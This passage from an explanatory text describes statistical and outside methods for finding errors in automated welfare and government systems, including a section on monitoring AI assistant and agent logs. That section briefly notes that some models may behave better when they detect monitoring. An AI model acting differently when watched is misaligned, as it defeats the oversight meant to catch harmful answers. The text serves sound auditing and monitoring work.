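China's channels seem to work best when local officials defy the central government, many people notice at once, and the victims can find one another, as happened in Henan. The human rights lawyer Xie Yang was in a weaker position seven months earlier. He wrote on Twitter, which China blocks, that his health code had turned red on the morning of a flight to Shanghai, where he planned to visit the mother of an imprisoned citizen journalist. He accused the authorities of interfering with it. Whether or not he was right, he had no group of fellow victims to compare codes with, and national leaders had little reason to defend a dissident's freedom to travel.

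The housing program's errors could last for years for a different reason: each family would complain alone, and the city would decide which complaints to pass on. National leaders might not find out, even though they do not want the office to refuse entitled families and might well punish a mayor who hid the problem.

When the central government intends the harm, giving it more information may make things worse. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) includes Xinjiang's surveillance among the systems that work as the government intended. A Uyghur family's petition against a detention would go to the state that ordered it. An official who softens the policy without permission, as Wang Yongzhi did by releasing detainees, risks prosecution once the central government finds out.

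## Statistical checks inside the agency that runs the system

An agency can investigate how often its system is wrong without waiting for complaints or relying on newspapers or courts, because it has the file of every person it refused, including those who never objected. The methods are old and mostly cheap. They work best on faults that appear suddenly or affect some groups more than others, and many miss faults that were there from the first day.

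Suppose the housing program now serves a whole country. The national agency decides 1.25 million applications a year and denies 100,000 of them, or 8 percent. Of these denials, 10,000 are wrongful, though the managers don't know it. All figures for this agency are invented.

### Deciding a random sample of cases again

In a *random re-review*, independent reviewers decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the system's answer. A reviewer would receive the family's application and documents, but not the score or the refusal, and might phone the father to ask about the two flats.

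The number of cases to review depends on how rare the errors are. If a share p of all denials is wrong, a randomly chosen denial is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, that probability has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

| Share of denials that are wrong | Cases to review |
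|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of denials, so an agency with 10 million denials learns about as much from 299 cases as one with 100,000. Small offices have to review a larger share of their denials. A town with 500 a year would have to review nearly half of them to have the same chance of finding a 1 percent error rate.

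A single error shows that the agency makes mistakes, but not how many. Suppose the agency issues 100,000 denials a year, and reviewers check a random sample of 400 and find 40 wrong, or 10 percent. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03, so the true rate is roughly 7 to 13 percent, or 7,000 to 13,000 wrong denials a year. If each review takes five hours, this estimate takes about one employee's working year. Halving the margin would require reviewing four times as many cases.

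The United States runs a large programme of this kind for unemployment benefits. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, each state draws random samples of its denials every week, at least 150 a year for each of three types of denial. Investigators read the file and try to contact the claimant, the employer and anyone else with relevant information. Unlike the reviewers in the definition above, they know what the agency decided, and they work for the state. The table gives the results for the year to June 2023.

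| Reason for denial | Denials | Reviewed | Wrong | Wrong and still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned too little before losing the job | 1,430,307 | 7,469 | 11.26% | 9.58% |
| Way the job ended, such as quitting | 1,406,929 | 7,719 | 11.05% | 9.36% |
| Other conditions, such as looking for work | 3,296,361 | 7,726 | 12.94% | 10.79% |

Fewer than 23,000 reviews were enough to estimate that about 740,000 of 6.1 million denials were wrong. About 620,000 of these errors remained uncorrected by the agencies or appeal bodies when the reviewers finished, though some appeals may still have been pending. The reviewers checked only the stated ground for each denial, so some applicants counted as wrongly denied might have failed on another ground.

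The programme shows how such a check can weaken without anyone abolishing it. Delaware completed reviews of only 9 of the 155 low-earnings denials it had sampled and found no errors. The federal table lists its error rate as 0.00 percent, plus or minus 0.00, but by the formula above, nine correct cases are compatible with any error rate up to about 28 percent. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) notes that the national share of earnings denials that were wrong reached 17.68 percent in 2020, and that there are no figures for 2021 because of the pandemic.

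An agency also has to decide what counts as an error. In the US food benefit programme SNAP, reviewers check cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that the decision itself was wrong in 17 percent of these cases in the 2023 fiscal year. The headline rate, which also includes late actions, faulty procedures and unclear letters, was 44.5 percent. The invented family's letter gave "unmet conditions" as the reason, so it might count as an error under the broad measure even if the refusal had been correct.

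These errors remain common despite being measured. The broad SNAP rate rose from 23 percent in 2016 to about 45 percent in 2023, and was still 43.81 percent in 2024, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). New Mexico's rate in 2024 was 53.56 percent. Its target for the following year was 1 percent or less, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report*.

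### Why appeals are a poor substitute

Appeals are an easy source of re-reviews, because somebody else examines the case and the agency only has to count the results. But they aren't a random sample, since people choose whether to appeal. Suppose the housing agency refuses 100,000 people, 10,000 of them wrongly. If 2 percent of those refused appeal and half of them win, the agency learns of only 1,000 errors. A manager who counts successful appeals will think the problem is a tenth of its true size, while one who uses the success rate might conclude that half of all refusals are wrong, when the true figure is 10 percent.

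Michigan later reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty but had not appealed, and it reversed about 44,000 of them, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). A count of successful appeals would have missed all of these reversals.

Appeals help an agency learn what kinds of error occur, because each successful one comes with an explanation. If the agency also has reviewers check refusals, they could note which of the wrongly refused people had appealed. This would show roughly what share of wrongful refusals are appealed.

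### Raising an alarm when the denial rate jumps

Re-reviews take months. A simpler check uses only the weekly denial rate, which any agency can count, and raises an alarm when it has been too high for too long. Factories have used this method, the *cumulative sum*, since the 1950s to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. Each week, the agency calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k).

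Here x_t is this week's denial rate, m is the normal rate, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S_t is the running total of the weekly differences x_t − (m + k). It never falls below zero, so a run of weeks with low denial rates can't hide a later rise. When S_t exceeds a limit h, someone has to investigate.

Suppose the normal denial rate m is 8 percent, k is 1 percentage point and h is 5 points. One Monday, a faulty update raises the rate to 11 percent.

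| Week | Denial rate | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 8% | 8 − 8 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| First week after | 11% | 11 − 8 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Second week after | 11% | 2 | 4 |
| Third week after | 11% | 2 | 6 (alarm) |

By the end of the third week the agency has issued about 2,200 extra denials. Without an alarm, the same fault would produce 37,500 in a year. An ordinary alarm set at, say, 12 percent in any one week would never have gone off.

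Smaller faults take longer to find or go undetected. A rise to 9.5 percent adds half a point a week to the running total and sets off the alarm in the eleventh week. A rise to 9 percent adds nothing, although it means 12,500 extra denials a year. The agency could detect it by lowering k, since with 24,000 decisions a week chance moves the rate by only about 0.2 points. But rents, school terms and changes in the law also move the rate, and staff would have to investigate each of these shifts if the setting were more sensitive. In a town office with 50 decisions a week, chance alone moves the rate by nearly 4 points, so the office would do better to count by the quarter.

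The method also works for other figures, such as the share of appeals the agency loses or the share of people who don't answer its letters, both of which gave early warnings in Robodebt. An agency should track at least one of these, because a denial rate can stay level while errors grow. If the program wrongly refuses 300 more families a week and wrongly accepts 300 others, the total number of refusals doesn't change.

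A cumulative sum can't detect a fault that was present when the counting began. If the housing agency started its weekly series on the day it launched the program, the false matches are already included in the "normal" 8 percent. The agency needs figures from before the launch, and has to collect them before it switches off the old system. A similar problem arises if managers reset m to the recent average every few months, because each reset makes any slow rise in the rate part of the new normal.

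Even large organisations find this step hard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4) collected problems from 87 papers and from three workshops with more than 250 participants. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a review. The report found no agreed standard for either.

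### Comparing groups and regions

A fault that doesn't show in the overall refusal rate may be obvious in the rate for one group. Suppose 250,000 of the housing agency's applicants have very common surnames and the other million do not. The agency refuses 11 percent of the first group and 7.25 percent of the second, so the overall rate is still the usual 8 percent. The gap between the groups is about sixty times what chance would produce in groups of this size.

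That doesn't yet prove a fault. People with common surnames might have higher incomes or live in regions with stricter rules. The agency can check by reviewing 400 random denials from each group. If reviewers find 120 errors among people with common surnames and 10 in the other group, the error rates are 30 percent and 2.5 percent, and name matching is an obvious possible cause. A single sample of 400 from all denials would have included only about 110 people with common surnames.

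In Georgia's unemployment office, a low average error rate masked a high rate for one type of denial. Weighted by the number of denials, about 4.6 percent of the office's denials in the federal review were wrong, compared with 12.1 percent nationally. But the rate was 34.81 percent for denials over low earnings, against 2.29 percent for denials over how a job had ended and 0.71 percent for the rest. O'Rourke found that incorrect wage records accounted for 98 percent of the errors in Georgia's decisions about earnings, and that among people the state had paid, the wage records were correct only half the time. The remedy would therefore start with what employers report and how the office records it.

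In California, the same kind of breakdown led to a different conclusion. The reviewers found a mistake in 97 percent of denials over earnings, but the denial itself was wrong in only 26 percent. Most of the mistakes came from failing to check properly whether a person's most recent wages would qualify them, and those wages usually would not have. However, breaking the results down this way soon leaves few cases in each category. One of O'Rourke's figures for California, an error rate of 81 percent, is based on 12 reviews.

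Comparing states with each other is harder than comparing groups within one state. O'Rourke declines to rank Georgia against California because their rules on earnings differ. In SNAP, which states administer under national rules, the broad error rate in 2024 ranged from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia. A range this wide gives federal officials a reason to visit both states, at least to check whether South Dakota's reviewers are as strict as Georgia's.

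An agency can compare only the groups it records. If it doesn't hold data on ethnicity or disability, perhaps because the law forbids it, it has to rely on rough substitutes such as postcodes or surnames. It also needs to allow for chance when it makes many comparisons. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, applied to 200 districts every month, will flag about ten districts a month even if nothing is wrong.

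Equal figures across regions or groups can also mislead. Robodebt's averaging could produce false debts for anyone with uneven earnings in any region, so comparing regions might have shown little. If one group is poorer than another, a larger share of its members are entitled to help, so an agency that refuses 8 percent of each group may be treating the poorer group worse.

### Checking the incoming data

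The agency can also monitor the program's input data. Suppose the program uses birth dates to tell apart men with the same name, and 2 percent of the land register's records have no birth date. Then the register changes its file format, and the share rises to 15 percent. The program will now confuse more people, but the agency can notice the missing dates on the day the file arrives, before the program has refused anyone because of them.

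Statisticians call such a change in the incoming data *input drift*. Banks often measure it with the population stability index, which compares each category's earlier share e with its current share a:

index = sum of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e).

For the records without and with a birth date, this gives

(0.15 − 0.02) × ln(0.15 ÷ 0.02) + (0.85 − 0.98) × ln(0.85 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.26 + 0.02 = 0.28.

By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 is a large change that someone should investigate. This is one of the easiest checks to run because the agency doesn't have to know which denials are wrong. It does need a saved copy of the earlier data, or at least of the shares.

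For the same reason, drift is only an indirect sign of harm. The data change every September when students apply, and the program may handle them well. Harm can also occur without drift. If parliament raises the income limit and nobody updates the program, applicants' incomes look the same as last month while the program refuses thousands of newly entitled families. A register that had always lacked 15 percent of its birth dates would also never set off the alarm. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift and declining performance among the unsolved problems, partly because confirming a decline requires correct answers to compare with, and these often arrive late or never.

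### Deciding some cases without the program

An agency can find faults that were there from the start by deciding a small random share of cases without the program. Suppose a lottery picks 2 percent of applications, or 25,000 a year, and clerks decide them without seeing the program's score. The clerks refuse 7.2 percent of these, while the agency refuses 8 percent of the rest. Because the applications were picked at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. The program therefore adds about 0.8 percentage points to the refusal rate, with a margin of error of about 0.3, or roughly 6,000 to 14,000 extra refusals a year.

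This comparison works even if the agency starts it six years after launch and has lost all its old figures. But it shows only how the program's decisions differ from the clerks'. Clerks also make mistakes and might be too generous, so the agency should have independent reviewers check denials and approvals from both groups. At 20 minutes each, the 25,000 decisions would occupy about four employees for a year. Cases must also be assigned by a real lottery, because the comparison is invalid if supervisors give the clerks the easy ones.

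The same idea solves a problem with systems that predict what people will do. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) calls this the problem of *selective labels*, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases, and points out that the standard statistical corrections often don't solve it.

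The housing agency can't see the outcomes for people it never inspects. Suppose inspectors visit the 10,000 applicants with the highest fraud scores and find 3,000 cheats, a success rate of 30 percent. The agency also sends inspectors to 500 applicants chosen at random from the other 1.24 million, and they find 10 cheats, or 2 percent. That suggests about 25,000 cheats among the applicants the program passed over, though with only 10 cases the true number could be anywhere from 12,000 to 45,000. Despite its 30 percent success rate, the program would have found perhaps one cheat in nine. The random visits would also show whether the people it singles out cheat more than others.

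If an agency can't run a lottery, differences in how its staff make decisions may partly replace one. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that a case whose outcome is unknown under one decision-maker might have had a known outcome under another. Suppose the agency assigns applicants to inspectors more or less at random, and one inspector visits twice as many homes as a colleague. The agency can then use the additional visits to learn something about the people the colleague skipped.

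But inspectors also use information that never enters the file, such as a nervous voice on the phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the records alone may then give only a range for how well an algorithm would do. To get a single figure, an analyst has to assume that cases with and without a known outcome are alike once their recorded details match. A lottery removes the need for this assumption.

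### When the "correct" answer is wrong

To count errors, the agency needs correct answers to compare with, and it may get them from the source that caused the errors. If the reviewer looks up the father in the same land register, under the same name, the two flats appear again and the refusal looks right. Suppose 28 of the 40 errors in the sample of 400 came from the register. Reviewers who only reread the file would find the other 12 and report an error rate of 3 percent instead of 10.

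A call to the applicant can prevent this, but investigators often don't get to speak to them. In the US unemployment reviews, investigators did not interview the claimant in 57 percent of the denials over earnings and in 43 to 49 percent of the others. Claimants had moved or found work, so investigators relied on agency records, employers and other third parties. The U.S. Department of Labor considers these sources sufficient for an informed decision, and they may well be when the problem is a missing payslip. But the review is more likely to miss a mistake that only the claimant could have corrected.

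Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, which matters most when real errors are rare. Suppose they recognise 80 percent of wrongful denials but wrongly overturn 3 percent of correct ones. If the true error rate is 10 percent, they will report

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 10.7 percent,

which is close. If the true rate is 1 percent, they will report 3.8 percent, nearly four times too many. An agency can estimate how reliable its reviewers are by giving some cases to two of them separately and counting how often they disagree.

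Agencies sometimes judge a system's accuracy by their own success figures. A fraud model trained on past fraud findings will treat every false accusation that nobody overturned as proven fraud. Robodebt's managers made the same mistake with a simple percentage when they announced that 80 percent of letters had led to a debt, because that figure counted false debts that nobody had overturned.

Re-review is least likely to find a problem when the rule itself is unlawful or unfair. A reviewer whom Human Services had told to accept income averaging would have recalculated each false debt and found it correct to the dollar. Re-review can catch a bad rule only if reviewers apply the law rather than the agency's manual, and are free to report it when the two differ. Because the agency samples only decisions it has recorded, it also misses families who never applied because a neighbour told them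 it was hopeless, and those whom a program left off a list.

### Reviewing the logs of AI assistants and agents

Suppose the agency adds an AI assistant that answers questions about the allowance. If it gives a fluent but false answer, such as telling a family that they earn too much, the family doesn't apply, so there is no denial to sample. The evidence is in the conversation log, but there are far too many conversations for staff to read.

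Companies that provide such systems therefore review logs automatically, in several layers that Sidhu and colleagues describe. Quick filters check questions and answers while the user waits. Slower programs then examine the flagged conversations. Other programs periodically search the collected logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Each layer produces alerts that people have to sort through, and more sensitive settings produce more alerts.

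Sidhu and colleagues take their 38.3 percent figure for what such monitors miss from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed Microsoft's fault reports from June 2020 to February 2024. The figure is the share of faults in generative AI cloud services that engineers and customers reported. In other cloud services, they reported only 13.7 percent of the faults. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms, at 11.0 percent of their reports compared with 3.8 percent elsewhere.

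Part of the explanation is that the technology was new. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software, which measure things like failed requests. One monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4 percent of calls to other services failed within 60 minutes. A monitor like this misses false answers, because a call that returns one still counts as successful. Among the most serious faults, 14.5 percent involved bad output, such as poor answers or a broken content filter, and it was often users who noticed them.

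The figures come from one company and end in early 2024, so monitors have probably improved since. They also describe technical faults, mostly slow or unavailable services, few of which would count as harm to a member of the public. But the 38.3 percent is a share of only the faults that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many bad answers both the monitors and the users missed, because a family that believes a bad answer has no reason to report it.

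The agency can estimate that number by re-reviewing random samples of the logs. Suppose the assistant has a million conversations a year, and a second AI model reads them all and flags 20,000 as possibly wrong. Staff check a random 400 of the flagged conversations and find that half contain a false answer, which suggests 10,000 in total. They also check a random 400 of the 980,000 unflagged conversations and find 4 false answers, or 1 percent, which suggests 9,800 in total. The model has missed about as many false answers as it caught, and staff who read only the flagged conversations would not have found them. The estimate of missed answers is rough because it is based on only 4 cases, and the true number could be between about 3,000 and 25,000.

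AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, need fuller logs. If an agent searches the registers, reads the family's documents and drafts the refusal, the log should list each step and the version of the model that took it. A simple program can then pick out every refusal in which the agent never opened the proof of income. Rao and colleagues found that this is harder when several companies run parts of the system, because each has its own logs and nobody can see the whole sequence. One correct test run is also weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because the same instruction can produce different actions on different days.

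Several other problems in their report have no accepted solution. Logs contain private details about users, and the more of these an agency removes, the less a reviewer can learn from the logs. People can't keep up with agents that work quickly and at large scale, but AI reviewers need people to check them, and nobody has settled how to divide the work. Some models may behave better when they detect monitoring. User feedback has the same problem as appeals, because most people ignore the request and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

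Workshop participants raised two further questions that no sampling plan can resolve: how far anyone can trust an organisation's checks on its own compliance, and who has the power to act on the monitoring results.

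## Measuring a system from outside without its operator's help

An agency can avoid finding its own errors by not looking for them. *Outside measurement* means gathering evidence about a system without its operator's cooperation, for example by interviewing households, sending test cases to a public service, taking apart an app that staff use, or collecting data from volunteers.

### Asking households what they received

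A household survey starts from a random sample of households instead of the agency files that internal reviewers use, so it can also cover families who never applied and families whose files contain a mistake. Interviewers ask what each household received and about the facts that the rules depend on, such as income, rent and number of children. The researchers then apply the published rules themselves and count the entitled households that got nothing. The family in the housing example would report owning no flats and would count as entitled, whatever the land register showed.

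Suppose a tenth of households are entitled to the allowance, and a survey covers 5,000 households at €20 an interview, for a total of €100,000. About 500 of those households will be entitled. If the office has wrongly refused 60 of them, the estimated rate of wrongful refusal is 12 percent, give or take 3 points. If only 1 percent of households were entitled, the same survey would include about 50 of them, and the margin of error would grow to 9 points. Phone interviews, which governments have also used to check on their own officials, are cheaper but miss families without a phone.

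The Indian state of Jharkhand introduced fingerprint checks at the shops that sell subsidised grain. A machine compared the customer's fingerprint with Aadhaar, India's national identity database. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports an experiment on the effects of this automated authentication. The machines did not decide who was entitled to grain.

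In a part of Jharkhand with about 15 million beneficiaries, the state let the researchers choose at random which areas got the requirement first. Interviewers asked households in both the early and later areas how much grain they had received, and the researchers compared the answers with official figures for grain sent to the shops. The gap, known as *leakage*, is mostly theft.

The fingerprint requirement alone did not measurably reduce leakage. Roughly a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, and these received about 10 percent less than before. That loss is easy to miss in an average, which falls by only 2.5 percent if the other households lose nothing. The state later began to cut each shop's deliveries by the amount the shop should still have had in stock, according to the machines. Leakage then fell, but families also received less. Over the course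 of the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues objected in Ideas for India that summaries of the study wrongly suggested an experiment had shown that the fingerprint checks reduced leakage. The objection is fair, because leakage fell only after the state cut deliveries, and it did not introduce that cut at random. The figure of 1.5 to 2 million also covers this later period, so it is less certain than the 10 percent loss.

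Researchers needed the Jharkhand government's cooperation for the random rollout but not for the interviews. Without the rollout, they could still have counted families who went without grain, but they would have struggled to tell whether the machine had rejected a family or a shopkeeper had cheated them. Even without a random rollout, a survey would be a large improvement where outsiders have only interviews to go on, as with Takaful in Jordan.

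A government can also easily stop a survey by denying a permit or arresting the interviewers. China requires foreign organisations to use a licensed local firm and get official approval for social surveys. Even when interviews go ahead, fear can distort the answers.

### Sending matched test cases

In a matched test, researchers send a service two requests that differ in only one trait, such as the applicant's surname, and repeat this many times. If the service refuses one version clearly more often, the trait probably affects the decision.

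Researchers have measured officials' behaviour from outside even in China. *Ingroup Bias in Official Behavior* (Distelhorst and Hou, 2014), a national experiment, found local officials 33 percent less likely to help citizens with Muslim names. *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, by the same researchers, analysed responses to more than 1,200 appeals sent in the names of invented citizens through the "Mayor's Mailbox", a channel for contacting local officials. People answered these requests, but the same design would work on an automated reply system. Asking for help or information is legally safer than filing an invented claim for money, although it still takes up officials' time.

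A matched test needs more cases than one might expect. Suppose researchers want to detect a 5-point difference in refusal rates. Pairs in which both requests get the same answer say nothing about which version does worse, so the usual test, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs with different answers. If D is the share of such pairs and d is the difference in refusal rates, the number of pairs needed is roughly

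n = 7.84 × D ÷ d².

The factor 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. Suppose the service refuses both requests in 4 percent of pairs, only the majority surname in 6 percent and only the minority surname in 11 percent. The refusal rates are then 10 and 15 percent, D is 17 percent, and

n = 7.84 × 0.17 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 533 pairs, or 1,066 requests.

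| Share of pairs with different answers | Pairs needed to detect a 5-point difference |
|---|---|
| 5% | 157 |
| 17% | 533 |
| 30% | 941 |

The top row describes a program that always gives the same answer to the same request and never refuses only the request with the majority surname. The bottom row is closer to an office where the answer depends on which employee opens the email.

A small test can miss discrimination by a service. *Do Local Government Officials Discriminate Against Migrant Workers?* reports a 2015 experiment with mayors' mailboxes in 151 Chinese prefectures. Each mailbox received two emails about health insurance, one written as if by a migrant worker and one as if by a city resident. The study found no unequal treatment. But if 30 percent of the pairs got different answers, a test with 151 pairs would reliably detect only a gap of about 12 percentage points or more between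 the two groups.

### Testing chatbots in local languages

Chatbots are the easiest systems to test this way because anyone can send them questions. For *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) wrote a request in the voice of a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She asks for help with a letter that apologises for having refused and promises to comply. The researchers sent eight versions of the request, each in nine languages, to seven AI models seven times, which produced 3,528 replies.

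GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models declined to write it in 70 percent of English replies but only 20 percent of Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined in 84 percent of English replies and 2 percent of Chinese ones, so testing only in English would have made it look fairly safe. Refusal rates were also an incomplete measure, because replies in Catalan, French and Spanish contained the letter more often than English replies but were better on average at naming the boyfriend's behaviour as control and telling the woman she was not to blame.

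The study also shows why the pairs with different answers matter. The five models declined more often when the boyfriend claimed to be protecting the woman than when he said an earlier partner had cheated on him. The gap was 15.7 percentage points in both Hebrew and Chinese, with 70 pairs in each language. Only the Hebrew gap was statistically significant, because the Chinese replies included more pairs that differed in opposite directions.

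When a test collects few answers, a gap between languages may be due to chance. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design?* put the same questions to four chatbots in English, Tamil and Sinhala. On voting procedures, 21.9 percent of answers were false or misleading in both Tamil and English, compared with 17.2 percent in Sinhala. The organisation saw "a clear linguistic inequality". But with only 64 answers per language, the gap was 14 false or misleading answers against 11, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

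A more useful finding from Sri Lanka was that all four chatbots, when asked in Tamil how to register to vote, described the online procedure correctly but also sent people to regional offices, which did not register voters for this election. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm an error like that from a few screenshots, without statistics.

Finding correct answers to check a system against can be the hard part of testing it from outside. The Open Data Institute could test AI models on more than 22,000 questions about British public services because the government publishes authoritative answers on its website. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models gave many correct answers, but that the quality of their answers varied a good deal. In Sri Lanka, the election commission's site had no current list of candidates, and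 chatbots named people from past elections.

The two versions of a request must also differ only in the trait under test, which is hard to achieve. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined a collection of tweets in African American English that online workers had "translated" into standard English. In more than 10 percent of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the translation. A model that responded badly to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

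For their own test, Harvey and colleagues used software based on linguists' records of English dialects. They typed 720 prompts by hand into the phone app of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. When they asked in standard English whether a jacket was machine washable, Rufus gave the care instructions, but when they asked "this here jacket machine washable?", it linked to other jackets. Overall, its answers were worse in the minority dialects, and typing errors widened the gap.

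Sending prompts usually takes little work compared with judging the replies. Chang and colleagues had two AI models grade every reply and people settle the cases where the models disagreed. Ten native speakers also checked 542 of the replies and counted 57.6 percent as refusals, compared with 59.8 percent under the AI-based grading. An error of 2 points would matter when looking for a 5-point gap, particularly if the graders were less accurate in some languages than in others.

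Testing a chatbot from outside shows how it answers, but not whether its answers harm anyone. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit in English and Chinese, warns that it cannot show whether users notice or act on an answer that doesn't apply to them. Testing through a developer's programming interface may also miss instructions or filters that a welfare office, for example, has added to its own chatbot.

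### Taking apart the software that staff use

Some operators give part of a system to thousands of employees, and outsiders may obtain a copy. Police and other officials in Xinjiang used a phone app to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people for investigation. The app had been publicly available online, according to Taipei Times (2019), and Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018.

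The organisation then hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to *reverse-engineer* the app, which means working out how it functions from the finished software. Cure53 converted the app back into readable code, rebuilt many of its screens and translated them into English. It avoided anything that might alert the people running the app or its servers.

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes an app that contained detailed instructions for officials. Officials had to investigate people who used more electricity than "normal", used a phone registered to someone else, or left their home area without permission. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and marked 36 types of people for special attention. Much of the platform seemed to follow simple if-then rules, although the authorities had advertised it as sophisticated. The app also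 scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks.

Code can mislead because developers leave unused parts in their software. Human Rights Watch had suspected that police used the app to scan books and check them against a list of banned titles. Cure53 found code for looking up books but no sign that the app ever ran it. The app also contained login code from the face recognition company Face++, but that code did not work.

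Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) grades each of its 24 findings by certainty to separate guesses from firm results. It marks three as "proven", one as "evident", 15 as "assumed" and five as "unclear". The proven findings include the collection of people's blood type and political views.

The technical analysis of the app took ten days, not counting preparation and writing. In 2019 Cure53 spent fifteen days on a similar analysis of another app. The method therefore takes little time once somebody has a copy of the app, but passing on that copy may be a crime. Decompiling software can also break copyright or computer misuse laws, so the work is safer to do in another country. Human Rights Watch showed its screenshots to an unnamed person who knew the app and confirmed that they looked right.

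The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they saw the instructions but not the results. Some of the results came out later in leaked police files. The central system remained "largely a black box", and the researchers examined only one version of the app, from November 2017.

In the housing office, researchers with a copy of the clerks' app might find that a score above 70 leads to a refusal. They would probably not find the false name match, because it happens on a server. As more software runs on servers and staff use it only through a web browser, researchers will have less code to examine.

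### Volunteers' devices and donated records

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) measures internet censorship through an app, OONI Probe, that volunteers run on their own connections. The app tries to open websites and messaging services. For websites, a computer elsewhere tries the same address. If only the volunteer's attempt fails, somebody may be blocking the site. OONI has published more than two billion measurements since 2012, along with its methods and software, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

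An open project like this has to expect bad data. OONI's *From Heuristics to Anonymous Credentials* compared the reported and apparent origins of 16,139 test requests from March 2025. The two differed in 7.41 percent of cases, mostly because volunteers were using a VPN, which sends their traffic through another network. Most of the late or wrongly dated results from Linux computers came from Venezuela, where partners had set the wrong time zone on some devices.

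An unofficial version of OONI's app was sending about 200 measurements a minute, all labelled as coming from China, while 99 percent of sources sent no more than about 54. OONI could not identify who was behind it. The project found no significant volume of false locations that looked like deliberate tampering, but someone who wanted to hide censorship could flood the database with results showing that everything works. OONI is introducing anonymous credentials, which can show how long a device has taken part and how many measurements it has sent without revealing whose it is.

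OONI's approach works because a device can test a website repeatedly and compare the result with one from elsewhere, but a phone cannot test a housing decision this way. The closest equivalent is for people to donate records they already have, such as refusal letters or chatbot conversations. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project asked people to request their files from the country's main credit bureau and donate them, so that outsiders could study how the bureau scores people.

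Like people who appeal, volunteers are not a random sample. Suppose a national housing agency refuses 100,000 families, 10,000 of them wrongly, and a charity asks them all to send in their refusal letters. If 3 percent of the wrongly refused families respond and 0.5 percent of the others do, the charity receives 300 letters about wrongful refusals and 450 about correct ones. In that sample, 40 percent of refusals are wrong, four times the true rate. Adjusting for age or region would not fix this, because being wrongly refused itself makes a family more likely to respond. The letters could still show that many of the wrongly refused families have common surnames, which would suggest what to test next.

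OONI has a similar problem with geographic coverage. Volunteers are more likely to run its app in a capital city than in a village, so a lack of reports from the countryside does not mean that nobody blocks websites there.

### False alarms and danger to participants

A wrong accusation can be especially damaging where a government is looking for reasons to discredit its critics. Suppose researchers test 100 public services, of which 10 treat two groups differently. With the settings in the earlier formula, they detect 8 of the 10 but also flag about 4 or 5 of the 90 fair services, so more than a third of their accusations are false. If they retest every flagged service with new cases, about 6 of the unfair services remain flagged and probably none of the fair ones. The second round takes little work because it covers only about a dozen services.

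Testing a system from outside can put the volunteers who run the tests at risk of arrest. OONI warns that internet providers and governments may be able to see that a person is running its app, and that some countries may treat such measurement as espionage. By default, OONI publishes each result with the time, the network and the volunteer's approximate location, but volunteers can turn off publication and choose which sites to test. OONI knows of no user who has faced consequences, but this is only limited evidence of safety, because a person arrested in a country without a free press may have no way to tell anyone.

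Donated letters are riskier than network measurements because the operator has the originals. In a town with 500 denials a year, the office sends about ten denial letters a week. If a charity removes the name from a letter but publishes the date and the number of children, the office can probably identify the family in minutes. Publishing only totals is safer, provided the charity also protects the letters.

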